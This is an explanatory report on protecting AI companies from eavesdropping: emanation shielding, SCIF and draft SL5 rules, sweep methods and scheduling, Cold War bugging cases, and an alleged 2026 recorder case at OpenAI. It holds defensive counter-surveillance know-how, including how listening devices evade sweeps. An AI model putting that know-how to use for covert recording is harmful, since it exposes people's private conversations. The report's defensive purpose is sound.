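Computers, screens and cables give off weak radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and both can reveal something about the data the equipment is processing. An attacker with a good enough receiver might reconstruct part of that data from outside. Protection against these compromising emanations is called TEMPEST. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) suggests that a state could study an AI facility's power use and radio emissions for clues to the design of its models.

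The usual defences are metal shielding around the room, filters on power lines, fibre-optic cables in place of copper, and distance. Under the 2020 SCIF specification, a government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and recommends which of these a room needs. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, describe a 2025 overhaul that tightens the rules by making radio shielding part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and they expect many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild.

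According to the Security Industry Association, a January 2025 memorandum gives every SCIF in the country until the end of 2028 to comply with the directive, but Stolley and colleagues say contractors have four to five years, depending on the agency. A company planning a government SCIF should therefore get the current requirements and deadline from its own agency.

For conversations, a company can avoid most of this expense by leaving electronics out of the room, since paper and whiteboards emit no signals. Shielding can stop a hidden transmitter from sending speech out, but it has no effect on a recorder that stores the speech until someone collects it. Data centres need electronics, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emanations.

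### The draft standard for AI companies

Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts the SCIF rules to AI companies that want to defend against the most capable states. It divides buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones may hold protected information, including the company's most capable models, and any system with a network connection to that information must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no network path to protected information. A building can contain both kinds of zone, and a company can have Red Zones in several cities, connected by encrypted links.

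A Red Zone must be a complete enclosure that meets Sound Group 3 or 4. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them. Those windows must be shielded and may not open. The draft also requires TEMPEST protection and bans all wireless devices. Every entrance has two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance, SenL-5, needs a continuous escort.

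For further protection, the weights of the most sensitive models are kept in a separate part of the network called a Weight Enclave, which must be inside a single facility and use shielded racks.

The SCIF rules that apply depend partly on what the company wants to protect. The drafters distinguish a company concerned only with the theft of weights and encryption keys from one that also fears sabotage or the theft of insights. Soundproofing matters mainly to the second kind of company.

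The draft replaces the government's accrediting official with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. It leaves open whether a company's approval of its own rooms provides meaningful assurance. A security officer whose employer is losing money on an unused building will be under pressure to approve it, so an outside inspector would be safer. The draft also leaves open how much shielding the racks need, whether a Weight Enclave needs its own room or building, and how to separate Red Zones that share power, cooling and fire suppression.

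### Cost, time and the work that stays outside

The Security Industry Association says a compliant SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space. According to Stolley and colleagues, upgrading an old one may cost more than completely rebuilding it, and nobody can use it during the work. Neither source gives a dollar figure. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a proposal for letting outside auditors examine AI models in SCIFs, says they provide a lot of security for little investment. That claim is only a guess, because the paper leaves the cost analysis to later work.

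Accrediting a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months, and Stolley and colleagues expect longer waits as demand grows. They also warn of supply delays for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers. LANTERN's estimated lead is 7.6 months, so a company that wants to discuss a method like it in a SCIF has to start building the SCIF before it discovers the method. Installing door seals and phone lockers takes only days.

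The number of rooms also limits what a company can move into them. Suppose each person needs five hours of sensitive conversation a week, in groups of four, and each room is in use for 24 hours a week. LANTERN's 40 people need 50 room-hours, or about two rooms. A laboratory of 1,000 people would need 1,250 room-hours, or about 52 rooms. On these assumptions, a company could probably hold its design reviews and acquisition talks in secure rooms, but not every conversation about research.

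Work that depends on the internet, such as serving customers, using outside AI tools and working with open-source developers, has to stay outside the Red Zone. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. A company can keep one copy of a model in a Red Zone, but the copy that answers the public will always be more exposed.

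Nevo also rejected the idea that level 5 would put a whole organisation in a SCIF, because most work at a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights. The 2026 draft could affect many more people, because its Red Zones cover research software as well as weights, and every place from which staff connect to the protected network. Read literally, the rules would require a researcher who never touches the weights to hold the highest clearance or work beside an escort all day.

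The draft bans interactive programming inside Weight Enclaves, where all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the protected network, but only from a Red Zone. A company could reduce this burden by giving most teams older or smaller models in a Black Zone, provided those models don't contain the techniques it is trying to protect.

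## Searching for listening devices

Soundproofing does not protect against a recorder inside the room. Finding one takes a sweep, and no single instrument can find every kind of device. The US intelligence directive on sweeps addresses "a wide variety of technologies", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Directive on Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2008).

### How speech leaves the room

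It helps to sort listening devices by how they get speech out of the room, because most search instruments respond to that rather than to the microphone.

A simple recorder stores speech and sends no signal, so whoever planted it has to come back for it. At telephone quality, a 64-gigabyte memory card holds about three months of continuous talk, but the battery usually runs out long before the card is full.

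A radio transmitter sends speech out as people talk, or saves it and sends it in short bursts. The listener can receive it from a car outside without returning to the room. Other devices send speech along the building's existing wires, such as telephone, power or network cables.

Some eavesdroppers work from outside and need little or nothing in the room. A sensor on the far side of a wall can pick up the wall's vibrations, and a laser can measure the vibrations of a window. An attacker can also listen without planting a device by taking over the software of a phone, laptop or conference speaker, which already has a microphone and a connection.

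The Department of the Navy's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures Program* (2014) sorts most of the devices used against American interests into three groups: wired microphones, altered telephones or intercoms, and radio transmitters. It adds that spies have used many other methods and almost anyone can now buy suitable technology. The three groups don't include recorders, which are probably the simplest choice for someone who works in the building every day.

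### What each search method can find

A spectrum analyser is a radio receiver that shows how much power arrives at each frequency. In a city it picks up a great many legitimate signals, so the searchers have to work out which ones start inside the room. They can do this by moving around, because the strength of a signal depends on distance:

strength at the receiver ∝ transmitter power ÷ distance²

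A 10-milliwatt transmitter two metres away produces the same signal strength at the receiver as a 62.5-kilowatt television mast five kilometres away. If the searcher moves one metre closer to the transmitter, its signal becomes four times as strong, while the mast's signal hardly changes. In practice, reflections from walls and furniture make these changes less regular.

The analyser can't detect a device that isn't transmitting, and an older instrument may miss short bursts. For example, an analyser that scans its whole range once a second in 300 steps spends about 3.3 milliseconds on each step. A 10-millisecond burst has only a 1.3 per cent chance of coinciding with the right step, so it takes about 50 bursts before detection is more likely than not. Newer analysers monitor a wide range at once and keep a history, so they miss far fewer bursts.

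A non-linear junction detector can find electronics that are switched off. It sends out a radio signal at one frequency and listens for replies at exactly two and three times that frequency, the second and third harmonics. Plaster, wood and clean metal return almost nothing at those frequencies. Harmonics come from junctions where current isn't proportional to voltage, and every electronic chip contains such junctions. For a small voltage *V*, the current *I* through one is roughly:

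*I* = *aV* + *bV*² + *cV*³

If *V* varies as cos *ωt*, then *V*² contains cos 2*ωt*, the second harmonic, and *V*³ contains cos 3*ωt*, the third. A semiconductor junction conducts much better in one direction than in the other, so *b*, the coefficient of *V*², is large and the second harmonic is strong.

A corroded joint, such as a rusty nail against a bracket, has a thin layer of oxide between two pieces of metal and conducts about equally well both ways. Reversing the voltage therefore just reverses the current, which means *b* is close to zero and the third harmonic dominates. A strong second harmonic suggests electronics, and a strong third suggests rust. Searchers often tap the spot as well, because a loose corroded contact returns an unsteady signal when it moves and a soldered chip doesn't.

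The comparison isn't conclusive, since real joints are rarely perfectly symmetrical. The detector is also of little use on a television or a conference phone, which returns a strong second harmonic whether or not it contains a bug. The detector will miss a device that contains no semiconductors and may miss a well-shielded one.

A thermal camera shows the heat that a working device gives off. A surface in still air loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. A device with 20 square centimetres of surface that uses a tenth of a watt therefore becomes about five degrees warmer than its surroundings, which is easy to see with the camera. At a thousandth of a watt, the difference is 0.05 degrees, which is about the limit of a good camera. A warm television nearby or a thick panel in front can hide even the larger difference.

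X-rays show what is inside an object without opening it, but the searchers need to know what should be there. The best comparison is an X-ray of the same object taken before it entered the room. A team can't X-ray a whole office in an afternoon, so what it finds depends on which objects it picks.

To test a cable, technicians measure its voltage and resistance, listen for speech on it, and send a pulse along it. A splice or an added component reflects part of the pulse. Signals travel through a typical cable at about 200 million metres a second, so an echo that returns after 100 billionths of a second has travelled 20 metres in total, from a point 10 metres away and back. Some taps disturb a cable too little to produce a clear echo, and the test cannot detect devices that use no cable.

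A wireless and network inventory lists every device that uses Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or the office network and compares the list with the company's record of approved equipment. It is cheap, and software can repeat it all day. But it misses a recorder that never connects to anything. It also shows a conference speaker as approved equipment even if an attacker has taken it over, so technicians have to check the speaker's software, settings and traffic to detect the compromise.

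Searching by hand means looking behind, under and inside everything in the room. It can find any device that has a part in the room, but it is slow and depends on the searcher's knowledge. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history of Soviet devices in American embassy typewriters, describes an implant that American analysts examined at an ally's embassy in 1983. They concluded that only the best-trained technicians would normally find it by taking the equipment apart.

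The directives and histories of sweeps give no detection rates, so the ratings in this table are judgments based on how each method works.

| Method | Recorder | Radio transmitter | Device on wiring or network | Pickup from outside | Ordinary equipment taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum analysis | Misses it if it sends nothing | Good while it transmits | Misses most | Works only on radio methods, while they are active | Poor; its signals look normal |
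| Non-linear junction detection | Good, away from other electronics | Good, even when off | Good, away from other electronics | Misses it if nothing electronic is in the room | No help |
| Thermal imaging | Fair while running | Fair while running | Fair while running | Misses | No help |
| X-ray | Good, if the team picks the right object | Same | Same | Finds only a part hidden in the room | Finds added parts, not altered software |
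| Cable testing | Misses, unless it draws power from a cable | Same | Good | Misses | Limited |
| Wireless and network inventory | Misses, unless it connects | Finds Wi-Fi and Bluetooth only | Finds unknown devices on the network | Misses | Finds it only through odd traffic |
| Search by hand | Good | Good | Good | Finds only a part hidden in the room | Finds added parts, not altered software |

A team that brings only radio receivers can miss a recorder under the table that doesn't transmit. When the most likely culprit is an employee, searching by hand deserves most of the team's time.

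### Two Soviet devices that stayed hidden for years

In August 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Americans eventually found a listening device inside, a metal cavity with a thin diaphragm and no power supply. Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at it from a van outside, and speech moved the diaphragm, which changed the signal that came back. *Cold War* (2021), an online exhibit by the US National Security Agency, says the device was "virtually impossible to detect" when the beam was off.

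CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* assumes that the Soviets could listen for six years, but NSA's *“The Thing” and I* gives a shorter period. The carving probably spent its first years in storage and went up in the library of the ambassador's residence in 1949. State Department security officers thought the device had arrived around then, so it probably worked for three years at most.

In autumn 1951, an American officer investigating a tip heard a conversation from the ambassador's office on his receiver. His assistant walked around the office calling out "this is the north corner", then the east and the south. The signal soon disappeared, probably because the Soviets heard the assistant too. Technicians later took the room apart and found nothing. A metal detector also found nothing in the carving that year, though investigators later suspected that the Soviets had removed an earlier,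 larger device before the inspection.

Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, was more careful in September 1952. He moved into the residence as a house guest, and a colleague brought in his equipment under cover of a routine meeting. After three days, the new ambassador, George Kennan, began dictating a fake secret memo in the library while Bezjian listened with a receiver in the attic and heard Kennan's voice almost at once. While the dictation continued, Bezjian came into the library, had objects carried out one by one, and traced the strongest signal to the carving within four minutes.

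The typewriters took longer to find. Between 1976 and 1984 the Soviets got 16 altered IBM Selectrics into the embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. A device inside a metal bar in each typewriter sensed the movements that select each letter and sent the text out by radio in short bursts. The device recorded typing instead of speech, but it escaped the searches that teams use to find microphones.

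Maneki blames both Soviet skill and American mistakes. Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s, and their analysers couldn't register such short bursts. The Soviets could switch the devices off during an inspection, chose frequencies close to those of their television stations, and filtered out the harmonics that a non-linear junction detector picks up. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters, but he X-rayed only the motor and the parts connected to the power supply because he assumed that any alteration would be there, whereas the devices of that period ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that year, but nobody worked out what it was for.

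The NSA acted only after the discovery at the ally's embassy. In 1984 it replaced the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow, telling staff they were getting an upgrade, and shipped 11 tons of old machines to the United States. On the evening of 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether they had found a bug or an unfamiliar model, since some typewriters had memory circuits. By then the first altered machine had been in use for nearly eight years.

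Both discoveries started with a tip, not a routine sweep. A company can improve its chances of getting a tip by sharing details of any device it finds with the police and with other AI companies, which probably face the same attackers.

### A sweep from planning to report

The American armed forces publish some of their rules for sweeps, though the detailed technical manuals are secret. A company can adapt most of the published rules.

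The U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM) Program* (2019) tells units to assume that someone is already listening, so nobody may mention or request a sweep from inside the area to be searched. The unit receives a 90-day window instead of a date, and only people with an absolute need to know are told about the sweep. Members of the sweep team should be indistinguishable from the regular staff.

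A company has to be especially careful not to reveal a planned sweep through its own systems. An insider who saw an entry called "sweep" in a shared calendar, or an invoice that the whole finance team can open, would have time to remove a recorder. The head of security can book the room under an ordinary meeting title and have the sweep team arrive as audio-visual technicians. The team also needs floor plans, access to the networks and phones, and an administrator who can answer questions.

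The Air Force won't schedule a sweep for an empty room, because a listener might have switched the device off. Searching while the room is in use works for transmitters but is less practical for a hand search, which staff would certainly notice. A company can check for radio signals during a real but harmless meeting, as Bezjian did with the dictation, and search by hand after everyone has left.

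The baseline is a record of the room in its normal state. It combines the room's existing inventory and photographs with a list of approved devices on the network and a record of radio signals at different times of day, including some measurements from outside the building for comparison. The NSA made a thorough baseline for the equipment it sent to Moscow by X-raying every item and taking it apart before shipment, so that inspectors could later check for changes. The Air Force waits until a renovated room is finished, furnished and in normal use before sweeping it, since each chair or cable added afterwards would make the results less reliable.

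The team does the radio search first, while the room is in use. It then works around the room in a fixed order so it doesn't skip a wall. It uses the junction detector on furniture and plaster, tests the cables and looks inside everything that opens. It X-rays objects that are hard to open or don't match the baseline. Two people who search the same half of the room separately will catch some of each other's mistakes.

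Afterwards the team seals what it has checked. It can put numbered stickers that tear on removal over sockets, screws and equipment covers, and photograph each one. The next person to check the room can then see whether someone has opened a cover, though the seal can't prevent it. The NSA protected its Moscow shipment with staples that had microscopic markings and with plastic bags that it believed the Soviets couldn't copy.

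The team leader briefs the people responsible on the same day and sends a written report within 30 working days. If the report lists weaknesses, the Air Force unit has 90 days to say what it has fixed and which risks it has accepted. A useful report also records anything the team could not examine, such as a locked cabinet or a neighbour's side of the wall. The Air Force tells its units that even a clean report is not an absolute guarantee.

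The Department of Defense's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2014) allows commanders to install equipment for monitoring between sweeps if they have trained operators and a plan for responding to alerts. A permanent receiver is much more likely than a visiting team to catch a device that transmits for a few seconds a day. A camera and lock on the door are more useful against a recorder that doesn't transmit.

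The Air Force forbids its commanders to hire commercial sweep firms. Most companies have to hire one unless they train their own team, so they should treat the firm as an insider, with a confidentiality agreement and an escort. They should also test it. A security manager can hide ten harmless dummies that contain typical electronics but can't record, then count how many the team finds. Finding eight suggests a detection rate of 80 per cent, but with so few dummies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

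### How often to sweep

Neither the Navy nor the Air Force normally sweeps rooms on a schedule. They consider a clean result valid as long as the room stays secure, and approve another sweep after suspicious evidence, building work or uncontrolled access by outsiders. The Navy generally refuses to sweep places that people without clearance can enter freely, because it has found that such sweeps give occupants "a false sense of security".

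Dozens of people may use an ordinary conference room at an AI company in a week, so a sweep that finds nothing on Monday is weak evidence that the room is free of devices on Friday. The company can restrict access to the room, as the military does, or sweep it repeatedly. If it relies on sweeps, the main question is how long a device would stay in place before one found it.

Suppose sweeps come every *T* days and each has a probability *q* of finding a device that is there. Someone who plants a device on a random day has an average of *T*/2 days until the first sweep. It takes 1/*q* sweeps on average to find the device, so 1/*q* − 1 further intervals follow the first sweep:

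average days in place = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

| Interval between sweeps | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 68 days | 135 days | 405 days |
| 30 days | 23 days | 45 days | 135 days |
| 7 days | 5 days | 11 days | 32 days |

A monthly sweep that finds one device in five leaves devices in place for as long, on average, as a quarterly sweep that finds half, so a company can gain as much from searching better as from searching more often. If whoever opens the room each morning compares it with earlier photographs and has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a recorder, the average time to find one is about three days, which is shorter than with weekly professional sweeps. The company still needs professional sweeps because the morning check won't reveal anything inside a wall.

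The formula assumes that each sweep has an independent chance of finding a device, but a team that lacks the right method will miss the same device every time, as happened with the typewriters. If a quarterly sweep always finds 80 per cent of devices and never finds the other 20 per cent, the devices it can find stay in place for an average of 45 days, and the rest stay until someone changes the method or gets a tip.

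A predictable timetable is worse still, because an insider can remove the device the day before each sweep. Sweeping on a random day in each 90-day period prevents this. Some gaps between sweeps become longer, but at *q* = 0.8 the average time a device stays in place rises only from about 68 to 74 days.

None of these timetables reliably protects a single important meeting. If someone plants a recorder the evening before the meeting and removes it 24 hours later, quarterly sweeps at *q* = 0.8 have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and weekly sweeps about 11 per cent. For a board meeting on an acquisition, the company should sweep the room immediately beforehand and keep a guard at the door until the meeting begins. This sweep has an 80 per cent chance of finding a device already in the room, but it will not detect one that a participant later brings in.

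### What AI companies have announced

Anthropic's plan to search its offices for hidden devices dates from October 2024, though it is often dated to March 2025. NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, a CNBC story, was corrected because an earlier version had wrongly described the October measures as new.

In a post published on 15 October 2024, Anthropic listed safeguards it intended to introduce for more dangerous models. They included regular sweeps with "advanced detection equipment and techniques", extra sweeps in response to particular events or threats, searches of its premises for intruders, and tests of its physical security. The company called these descriptions non-binding. It also said that many of the security measures on the wider list were already in place, without saying whether the sweeps were among them.

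CNBC reported that Anthropic had confirmed setting up two other parts of the October plan, an executive risk council and an in-house security team, but did not report a similar confirmation for the sweeps. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the plan was meant to support, to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's control. Those are some of the people most likely to plant a good listening device in an office, though the company could still sweep for such devices.

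OpenAI also sweeps its offices, and it found the recorder in a sweep about two days after someone had put it there, Scripps News reported. Neither Anthropic's post nor the Scripps News report gives the interval between sweeps or the number of rooms, so we can't yet use the formula to estimate how well either company is protected. A company could publish its average interval without revealing any dates.

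### When a sweep finds something

Anyone who finds a suspicious object should leave it alone, say nothing near it and go elsewhere to tell the person responsible for the room's security. The Air Force and the Department of Defense want the area secured and normal work to continue as far as possible, so that the listener doesn't notice the discovery. They also want a list of everyone who knows about it.

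The first check is whether the object is something harmless, such as a forgotten phone or an adapter that the facilities team bought last week. The inventory and purchase records may settle this without anyone asking around. If they don't, the head of security should tell the company's chief lawyer and one senior executive in person or by phone, not by office chat or email, which the person who planted the device may be able to read.

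The next decision is whether to remove the device or watch it. Watching is most promising with a recorder, because someone has to collect it and a camera outside the door can show who. A listener using a transmitter may be a kilometre away and never come back. The device keeps picking up speech while it is being watched, so sensitive meetings have to move elsewhere for a believable reason, such as a broken screen. If the device could injure someone or catch fire, the room should be emptied before anything else is done.

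Once a company has good reason to think that someone planted a device, it should call the FBI before anyone touches it. Agents can obtain warrants and may already know of similar devices. If the company has to act before they arrive, one person should photograph the device in place with a clock in view, put on gloves, seal it in a bag, and write down the time and the name of each person who handles it. Plugging it into a computer to see what it contains could alter the evidence or infect the computer.

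The company must also work out what the listener may have heard. The last clean sweep may have missed the device. If each sweep finds 80 per cent of the devices present, one in five of the devices found will have survived at least one earlier sweep. The company should therefore list the meetings held before the last clean sweep as well as those after it, unless camera footage or the device itself shows when it was planted. The owners of the compartments discussed at those meetings can then decide which secrets to treat as lost.

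US federal wiretap law makes it a crime to use a device, or try to use one, to secretly intercept a private conversation without the consent of at least one participant. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the charge in the OpenAI case is "using or endeavoring to use" a device for this purpose. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the recorder captured anything useful. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

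Federal law generally lets a participant record a conversation, but California's consent rule is stricter. An engineer in San Francisco who secretly records his own team meeting may therefore break state law without breaking federal law.

The same laws limit what the company may do in response. Federal law restricts the use and disclosure of illegally intercepted conversations, so lawyers should decide who may play a recording that the company finds. The company should also settle the legal questions with its lawyers and the FBI before leaving a working device in a room where unsuspecting employees continue to talk. A sweep team that picks up a neighbour's phone call has no right to listen to it. The company also can't jam radio signals to protect a meeting, because federal law bans private use of jammers.

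## The recorder found at OpenAI in September 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's sweep team found a small recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s Security Scare*. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with unlawful interception under the federal wiretap law. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

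Most of what the public knows comes from the prosecution. OpenAI has published a short statement, and the defence has so far argued mainly about whether Alfozan should await trial in jail.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alfozan joins OpenAI | Prosecution |
| About mid-August 2026 | He asks an internal AI tool about meeting rooms | Prosecution |
| September | Office cameras show him near the executive conference room on ten days | Prosecution |
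| About 28 September | He installs the recorder | Prosecution, using OpenAI's estimate of the date |
| 30 September | OpenAI finds it | Prosecution and OpenAI |
| 5 October | A new camera films him looking behind the television; security staff find a second recorder in his bag | Prosecution |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him | Prosecution |
| 13 October | A court unseals the complaint; OpenAI announces that it has dismissed him | Court record and OpenAI |
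| 19 October | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refuses bail | Court record |
| 23 November | Prosecutors report dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from September | Prosecution |
| 24 November | Tse orders his release on a $1 million bond | Court record |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke the release | Court record |

### The complaint

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there, but that cameras repeatedly showed him nearby.

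Citing an FBI agent's affidavit, Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that between 24 and 30 September someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to get help building a recorder. Some of the prompts included the unique network address of the device that OpenAI later found, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). Prosecutors attribute the prompts to Alfozan partly because the account shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own chatbot account. They haven't charged his wife.

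No camera filmed anyone installing the recorder. On 28 September, the day someone compiled its software, cameras showed Alfozan near the room from 2.18 to 6.30 p.m.

OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), the complaint describes a ready-made circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon. Both descriptions can be accurate if the software was sophisticated. Either way, whoever planted the recorder needed access to the building but very little money.

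It is less certain that the recordings on it were encrypted. OpenAI and the Justice Department have said they were, but Gioino points out that the affidavit says only that they "may have been". OpenAI copied the memory card and couldn't recover or decrypt any of its files. A damaged card could produce the same result, so as of October it was not publicly known whether the device had captured any conversations.

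### What each control did

The sweep team found the recorder on 30 September, probably by hand or by eye, since a junction detector is of little use on a television. OpenAI estimated that the recorder had been in place for about two days. Finding it that soon seemed an excellent result until the November filing.

**Access to the room** was weaker. Only executives and their assistants could book it, but that rule didn't physically keep others out. According to the prosecution, Alfozan got in at least once in late September and again on 5 October. By the second date OpenAI had put a camera in the room and may have left the door open deliberately to see who came back, a reason it didn't have in September.

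None of the cameras was in the room or pointed at its door in late September, so they did not show who went in on 28 September. Footage of an employee near the door is weak evidence, because people walk past doors all day. Spending more than four hours there in one afternoon is harder to explain, unless he had work nearby.

The camera that OpenAI added after the discovery produced much better evidence. According to the affidavit, it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1.20 pm on 5 October. He could have been looking for a loose cable, but prosecutors can ask why an engineer with no permission to use the room was fixing its television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the footage as showing him planting a device, but neither Gioino nor the Los Angeles Times does. The footage can't show him planting the device that OpenAI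 had found five days earlier.

Security staff found the second recorder because Alfozan left his bag in a printer room the same day. They searched the bag, found his wallet, his identification and a similar circuit board, and kept the board. He reported the bag lost and collected it around noon the next day. He then wrote to the company to say someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, earphones, sunglasses and a power bank. His list, as Gioino quotes it, doesn't include a circuit board.

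Keeping the board preserved the evidence and took a possible recorder out of use, but its owner would then know someone had searched the bag, which made an arrest more urgent. Photographing the board and putting it back would have concealed the investigation for longer, but it would have risked letting him plant the board. OpenAI said it had evidence that he meant to place more devices around the building, so taking the board was probably right.

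The internal AI tool seems to have helped whoever chose the room. According to the affidavit, Alfozan asked it which rooms held six or more people, where senior staff met, where outside partners usually met, and about building addresses and calendars. The agent says Alfozan chose this conference room after asking these questions.

A new employee might ask any of these questions before booking a meeting, so an alarm for all of them would mostly flag people looking for a place to meet. OpenAI could have avoided the problem without guessing anyone's motives by applying its booking rule to the tool. Alfozan couldn't book the room, so he didn't need the tool to tell him who used it.

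The tool's logs later gave investigators a dated record of what Alfozan had asked. Fortune, which published Gioino's article, asked OpenAI whether it had received any alert about the questions before finding the recorder. The company had not replied when the article appeared.

OpenAI said that its own models helped it understand the device, work out where it had come from and identify him. The company's statement didn't explain how. One possible link is the network address, which appeared both on the device and in the chatbot prompts.

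Gioino says it is unknown whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI could search its customers' conversations for the address, which few employers can do. Such a company should decide in advance who may approve a search and what the searchers may look for. In this case the relevant account was linked to a person whom prosecutors haven't accused of anything. If the chatbot belonged to another company, investigators would have needed that company's records, and OpenAI's models must have found Alfozan some other way.

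**Removing a suspect's access** without warning him is hard. By the evening of 5 October OpenAI had footage of Alfozan behind the television and a second board from his bag, but the FBI didn't arrest him until the 9th. Dismissing him at once would have ended his access to the building, but it might also have prompted him to leave the country. According to the complaint, he, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His first lawyer, William Pernik, said the flight was prebooked.

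A company in this position can remove access in stages:

1. It first withdraws files and compartments that the suspect hasn't used for months and is unlikely to miss.
2. It then moves sensitive meetings elsewhere and limits large downloads, preferably for the whole team, so that he doesn't notice special treatment.
3. It restricts what the internal AI tool will tell him, because the tool can lead him to rooms and documents he doesn't yet know about.
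4. It ends all his logins, badges and remote sessions at the moment of the arrest, in case he has a program running or a friend with his password.

Someone has to watch the access he still has. If he starts to copy files in bulk, the company should cut him off immediately, even if that spoils the surveillance.

### What the November filing changes

On 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had recovered hundreds of audio files from Alfozan's personal computer. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, centinaia di audio sul PC dell’ex ingegnere arrestato* reports that dozens of them were recordings of meetings and conversations inside OpenAI in September. At a hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said that one device held 540 recordings, so prosecutors have tied only a minority of the files to OpenAI.

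Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government and that many may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which prosecutors say Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

Federal law generally allows an employee to record his own meetings, which he might do to avoid taking notes. Prosecutors say the evidence "strongly suggests" that Alfozan had neither attended many of the recorded meetings nor been authorized to attend them, and that nobody at OpenAI knew he was recording. These allegations are unproven, and his current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

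If the allegations are right, recording had gone on for weeks before the sweep. The recorder behind the television had been there only since about 28 September, and the chatbot prompts about building a recorder began only on 24 September, so any earlier files must have come from other equipment or from an earlier use of the same equipment. Someone could have put a recorder in the same room and removed it before a sweep, used another room that OpenAI searched less often, or left an ordinary phone or laptop running.

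The right fix depends on how and where the recordings were made. More frequent sweeps would help if someone brought a recorder in and took it out again, sweeping more rooms would help if the recordings came from elsewhere, and banning personal devices would help if someone used a phone. OpenAI can narrow down the possibilities by matching the recordings to its calendars, since the date and voices should show which meeting each one captured and where it took place.

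The filing also changes what the two-day figure means. In October it seemed to show that OpenAI swept the room often or had been lucky. If someone repeatedly planted a recorder and collected it a day or two later, though, any recorder the sweep team found would be recently planted, no matter when the team arrived. The two days would then reflect how long that person left a recorder in place, and would be almost no evidence of how often OpenAI searched.

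A rough calculation shows how easily such a recorder could escape. Suppose it is in the room on ten days of a 30-day month, and a sweep finds 80 per cent of the devices present:

chance that *m* sweeps find it at least once = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 10/30)^*m*

One sweep on a random day has a 27 per cent chance of finding a recorder, two have a 46 per cent chance and four have a 71 per cent chance. If a sweep finds only half of the devices present, four sweeps have a 52 per cent chance. These figures assume that a recorder was in the room on ten days. Cameras showed Alfozan near the room on that many days, but prosecutors haven't said that a recorder was inside on each of them. Even with weekly sweeps, a month of intermittent recording could plausibly go unnoticed.

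The discovery shows that the damage to OpenAI is larger, but it also makes the damage easier to measure. In October the company had only a card it couldn't read and had to guess what the listener might have heard. Investigators can now play recordings to learn which secrets were spoken, subject to the legal limits on using intercepted conversations. They still have no readable recording from the last days of September, so the company should treat everything said in the room in that period as compromised.

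Transcripts make the material much easier to search and pass on. At 150 words a minute, 40 hours of meetings come to about 360,000 words, or roughly two megabytes of plain text, which fits in one email. If an online service made the transcripts, it may hold copies. Investigators therefore need to find out where the files went as well as what they contain.

OpenAI could hardly have discovered any of this alone. It found the first device in its own building but had no right to search an employee's personal computer. A company that quietly dismissed the employee after the sweep to avoid publicity might have kept believing that it had lost at most two days of conversation.

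### Trade secrets and Saudi Arabia

OpenAI said in a statement on 13 October that it had no indications "at this time" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The November filing doesn't contradict this, because the statement didn't cover research plans, government briefings or business talks, the subjects people discussed in the room.

In October, senior officials went further than the complaint, which charged only unlawful interception and didn't explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. FBI Director Kash Patel said Alfozan had allegedly tried to capture conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications, The Korea Times reported.
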